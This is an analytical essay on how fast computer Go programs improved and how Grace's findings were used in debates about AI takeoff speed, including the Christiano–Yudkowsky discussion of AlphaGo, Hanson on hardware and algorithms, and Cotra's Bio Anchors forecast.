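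Later tests measured the value of extra computation in newer Go programs. *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, by Laskos, matched a neural-network version of Crazy Stone at ten seconds a move against the same program at five. The extra time raised its rating by 168 points on a phone and 147 on a computer 10 to 12 times faster. Each figure comes from only 80 games, so the first could plausibly be anything from 90 to 270. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo running on many machines won 77% of its games against AlphaGo on a single machine. It had 22 to 25 times as many processors and a lead of about 210 points, or a little under 50 points per doubling. This is well below Grace's 100 even though it comes from self-play, but the difficulty of coordinating many machines may explain some of the shortfall.

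Rerunning old programs might be easier in Go than in chess, because handicap stones can make games between very unequal programs informative. Silver and colleagues used handicaps this way to test AlphaGo. Without a handicap, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs, which is too lopsided to show much about the size of its lead. When it gave its opponents four stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

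## How the findings have been used in arguments about AI

Writers on AI have used two findings from Grace's work on Go, that programs improved by about one stone a year and that hardware and algorithms contributed roughly equally to the improvement. The first finding became more important after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. If programs were already gaining a stone a year, AlphaGo may have arrived about when expected. But if it was many years early, it is an example of the kind of jump that could put one AI developer far ahead of the others.

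### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

In September 2021, Christiano argued that AlphaGo was close to the trend in computer Go. He was in an online discussion, later published as a transcript, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the wider debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so people would see transformative AI coming. Yudkowsky thinks it could arrive with almost no warning, and he cites AlphaGo as an example of a technology that suddenly far outperformed its predecessors.

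Christiano cited Grace for the claim that Go programs improved by "about 1 stone per year from 1980 until 2015". He put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan. He judged from DeepMind's chart of ratings that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger, and that one of those stones came from using more computing power during games. The remaining gain was 3 to 4 stones, compared with the four predicted by the trend. He thought this version was already within one or two stones of the best human players, and that DeepMind could close the gap with still more computing power. He therefore considered beating the world's best player "really just not a big discontinuity".

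Grace's data end in 2013, so they don't show what happened between then and 2015. The top rank on KGS stayed at 6 dan from March 2012 until January 2016. Christiano's arithmetic still holds, but he compares only the start and end of the period, so a stall followed by a leap would give the same result as steady progress. AlphaGo's handicap games against Crazy Stone, a leading program at the time, put it more than four stones ahead, which is at least four years of ordinary progress.

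Christiano's figure for 2012 is reasonable, if slightly low. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post about a match that Zen19 won against an amateur, lists the program at 5 dan that year, and another Zen account reached 6 dan. The difference has little effect on his argument, because he took the size of AlphaGo's gain from DeepMind's ratings.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the unit. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps, and suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. Professional ranks are close together in handicap stones but might not be in Elo points. He considered going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years an enormous leap. He also wondered whether the programs had earned their amateur ranks under special conditions, such as short time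 limits.

The doubt about time limits is fair, because the best KGS ranks came from fast games. The charge of hindsight is weaker, because Grace was already using stones in 2013. Christiano explained that by "stone" he meant 230 Elo points, which DeepMind equates with one amateur rank. He had converted Elo points into stones, so converting them back makes little difference. AlphaGo's 4 to 5 stones are 920 to 1,150 points, or 690 to 920 without the stone from extra computing power. At the earlier rate, which he took to be 200 points a year, four years of progress would be 800 points.

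The later versions of AlphaGo are much harder to fit to the trend, and Christiano changed his mind about them during the conversation. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, was about 8 stones stronger again. He first put it five or six years ahead of the trend. He then calculated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some for the way self-play exaggerates rating differences, which gave seven to nine, but settled on ten as his best guess. He also conceded that he had understated how much of the gap AlphaGo closed on the way to beating Lee Sedol.

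Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was at least a decade ahead of the trend. Five years later he and Christiano agreed that DeepMind had produced something like a ten-year jump, but disagreed about which version had made it and what it implied. Christiano argued that such a jump was possible because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, and that jumps become rarer as a technology attracts more money. Grace's notes on effort support the premise. She lists nine programs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, as the work of individuals or pairs, and attributes most of the rest to university groups. Yudkowsky replied that advanced AI may depend on a new idea, as the first aeroplane did, in which case earlier investment wouldn't make its arrival smooth.

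### How the same slope gives different dates

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used almost the same rate of improvement as Christiano but reached a very different date. He wrote that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 and that programs had recently been improving by about 1 dan a year. At that rate, he said, they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". His note cites KGS rather than Grace, so he used similar data independently. A commenter on the 2021 discussion quoted the passage as evidence that AlphaGo was a real break from earlier progress.

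In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in his chart of Computer Go Server ratings and expected programs to overtake people in 2015. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo a year after that, in 2016.

Bostrom does not show his calculation. He may have counted every professional rank as a full step. Going from 6 dan amateur to 9 dan professional would then take ten steps, one to 7 dan amateur and nine through the professional ranks, or ten years at one step a year. But professional ranks are much closer together than that. On Wedd's scale, a 9 dan professional is only three stones above Zen's rank in 2012.

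The projection also depends on the starting date and on whether it uses the long-run rate or the slower rate after 2012. The table shows when a program would have reached the level of a 9 dan professional under different assumptions. Every row except the last uses Wedd's scale.

| Starting point | Stones gained per year | Stones still to gain | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone at 1 dan, December 2008 | 1 | 8 | December 2016 |
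| Zen at 5–6 dan, March 2012 | 1 | 3.5 | September 2015 |
| Zen at 7 dan, January 2016 | 1 | 2 | January 2018 |
| Zen at 7 dan, January 2016 | 0.26, the rate since March 2012 | 2 | September 2023 |
| Zen at 6 dan, 2012, each professional rank counted as a stone | 1 | 10 | 2022 |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, six months after the date implied by the second row and more than seven years before the date implied by the fourth. Grace's finding of one stone a year doesn't determine which row to use. AlphaGo's win would not have been very surprising to someone who trusted the thirty-year average, but anyone who had watched programs gain a single rank in four years had good reason to be surprised.

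Other programs were still a long way behind AlphaGo. Uberdude (2016) reported in a July forum post, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, that Zen had beaten a 6 dan professional in June with a two-stone handicap, a first for a commercial program. By Wedd's conversion, that makes Zen about 6.5 dan, only a stone better than in March 2012. AlphaGo had won even games against a 9 dan professional in March 2016.

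In a January 2016 interview quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016), Bostrom called DeepMind's Go technology "very much continuous" with the work of the previous several years. Playing strength could still have jumped, since DeepMind may have combined familiar methods on a scale that nobody had tried before in Go.

### Adjusting for hardware and effort

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made that argument in detail in early 2016, before the match with Lee Sedol. He did not cite Grace, but he asked much the same question about how much of the improvement would remain after allowing for hardware, effort and data.

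The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. DeepMind could raise AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000 by changing only the hardware, a gap Brundage described as the difference between amateur and professional play. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program darkforest. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of KGS games.

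DeepMind's comparison also left out the most recent programs. A version of darkforest had reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months before, and an experimental Zen had briefly held 7 dan, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Brundage thought including these programs would shrink AlphaGo's lead slightly but not remove it.

Adjusting for hardware and effort makes AlphaGo's jump in strength less mysterious, but hardware explains less of the jump than the size of the cluster suggests. The version of AlphaGo that won most of its games against Crazy Stone while giving it a four-stone handicap ran on a single machine, and the cluster added only about one more stone of strength. Effort is harder to adjust for, because nobody knows how strong Zen would have become if fifteen people had worked on it, and Grace couldn't find enough data to estimate how much effort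 affects progress.

Brundage also questioned whether experts had been as surprised as the press reported. Coulom had said in *Wired* that a win over a top player was about ten years off, but Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, had told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in past performance, but that a well-funded team was always likely to beat a trend set by small teams. He thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for funding and team size, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully.

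AI Impacts used Grace's data to measure how long programs took to pass through the range of human ability. If AI systems cross that range quickly in most fields, people will have little time between the first useful system and one that outperforms everyone. AI Impacts inferred from Grace's chart of recollected strengths that programs were better than beginners by 1987. It dated superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That autumn, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. The new version would therefore be the favourite against him even if the older one could win only slightly more than 11% of its games against him.

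Crossing the human range therefore took more than thirty years. It may have taken more than forty, given the British Go Association's description of a 1973 program as 20 to 25 kyu. The recollected ranks are the weakest part of Grace's data, but they would have to be very wrong to make the crossing look quick. But programs spent most of that time reaching strong amateur play. On Wedd's scale, 38 ranks separate a 30 kyu beginner from a 9 dan professional, and AlphaGo crossed roughly the last three or four in a single jump.

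### Why hardware and algorithms might improve together

The economist Robin Hanson saw an early draft of Grace's report, and in June 2013 he quoted its findings on chess, Go and physics simulations when asking why computer hardware and algorithms should improve at similar rates, given how differently they are developed. Large companies improve hardware through huge, closely coordinated projects. Hanson described the people who improve algorithms as something like small artisans who watch and copy one another.

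"Similar" is meant loosely here. One of Hanson's examples is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 (roughly 10 doublings) and algorithms a factor of about 43,000 (roughly 15 doublings). Grace discusses what seems to be the same example and thinks it was very likely chosen to show a large speedup.

Hanson considered several explanations and preferred the idea that better hardware leads to better algorithms, because programmers may always have plenty of promising ideas that they can't test until computers are fast enough. He later added the possibility that people already know of better algorithms whose advantages only appear on larger machines. He concluded that governments should subsidise research on hardware rather than algorithms, since better algorithms would follow anyway, and that AI systems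 would be less likely to make huge gains by rewriting their own algorithms. The second conclusion is directly relevant to the intelligence explosion that MIRI wanted to understand.

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett argues that the supply of useful computing power is the most important influence on AI progress. He cites Grace for the finding that algorithms and hardware have mattered about equally in several fields, and names integer programming, satisfiability and chess as examples, but not Go. His possible explanations for this coincidence resemble Hanson's, but he also includes theoretical insights that programmers can adopt at once on any machine. If most algorithmic progress does not come from such insights, a forecaster who concentrates on computing power is leaving out less than it seems.

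Go is poor evidence that hardware and algorithms improve at the same rate, because hardware's share of the gain depends heavily on the value of a stone. It is better evidence for Hanson's explanation that algorithmic progress depends on hardware progress, since both Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's neural networks needed faster machines. If that is typical, slower hardware growth would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

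### Cotra's forecast and what went wrong with it

The most influential use of Grace's report, and also the most indirect, was in Bio Anchors, a forecast Cotra published in 2020. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She then estimated when developers could afford that much, allowing for better algorithms that reduce the amount required. Her median date was in the 2050s.

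Cotra's main source on algorithms was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of programs that classify images. By 2019 the best of these needed about 44 times less computation to match a well-known 2012 program, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Grace's, but decided not to examine it in detail because it mostly predated the boom in neural networks and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. Instead she relied on Christiano's judgment that progress across the six domains was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

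That range doesn't fit all of Grace's results. Satisfiability solvers in competitions improved by 5–15% a year. If that figure refers to speed, the computation they needed halved only every 5 to 14 years. Cotra then assumed slower progress than these sources suggested, because researchers could aim directly at a benchmark for each of these narrow problems but not for transformative AI.

Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with foreseeing the growth in spending on data centres and finds that she went wrong mainly on algorithmic progress. His comparison uses a 2025 assessment by John Crox, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. The table shows the rates in the same units.

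| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano on Grace's six domains, fast end | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Christiano on Grace's six domains, slow end | 36 months | 1.3 times |
| Cotra's forecast, according to Alexander | about 32 months | 1.3 times |
| Epoch AI's data for recent AI systems | about 8 months | 3.0 times |

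Alexander says Cotra expected the effective computation available for training, which combines spending, chip prices and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference, measured in doublings. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the expected date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Very little of this error comes from Grace's work on Go. Cotra did not use the Go results directly, and it is unclear how much they influenced Christiano's range. Even the fast end of that range, unadjusted, would have removed only about a third of the shortfall. The halving time of 10 to 12 months worked out above for Go, using an average value for a stone, would have removed about half. But that would have been luck, because Go halving times refer to the computation a program uses to choose a move,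 whereas Cotra needed to know how much computation it takes to train a system. Monte Carlo programs of Grace's period did most of their computation during the game.

Alexander's explanation is that the measured rate depends heavily on the task. Matching the 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019, while progress at the frontier of AI has been much faster.

Estimates of the recent rate may have problems too. In a 2025 note, Parker Whitfill examined Epoch's estimate for language models, which is probably the source of the 3.0 in the table. Such estimates compare systems of different dates and sizes and attribute to algorithms whatever improvement computing power doesn't explain. If the developers with the best algorithms in a given year also tend to use more computing power, the calculation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to computing power and underestimates algorithmic progress.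 It overestimates that progress if the best algorithms tend to be run with less computing power. In Whitfill's simulation the error reached a factor of four in either direction. A more speculative calculation suggested that Epoch's figure might be nine times too high, though Whitfill calls the evidence for this weak.

AlphaGo combined the best algorithm with the biggest machines, but in 2008 Crazy Stone did about as well as MoGo with a tiny fraction of its processors. Grace largely avoids the bias that arises when better algorithms run on bigger machines, because her value for a hardware doubling comes from tests that changed only the number of playouts.
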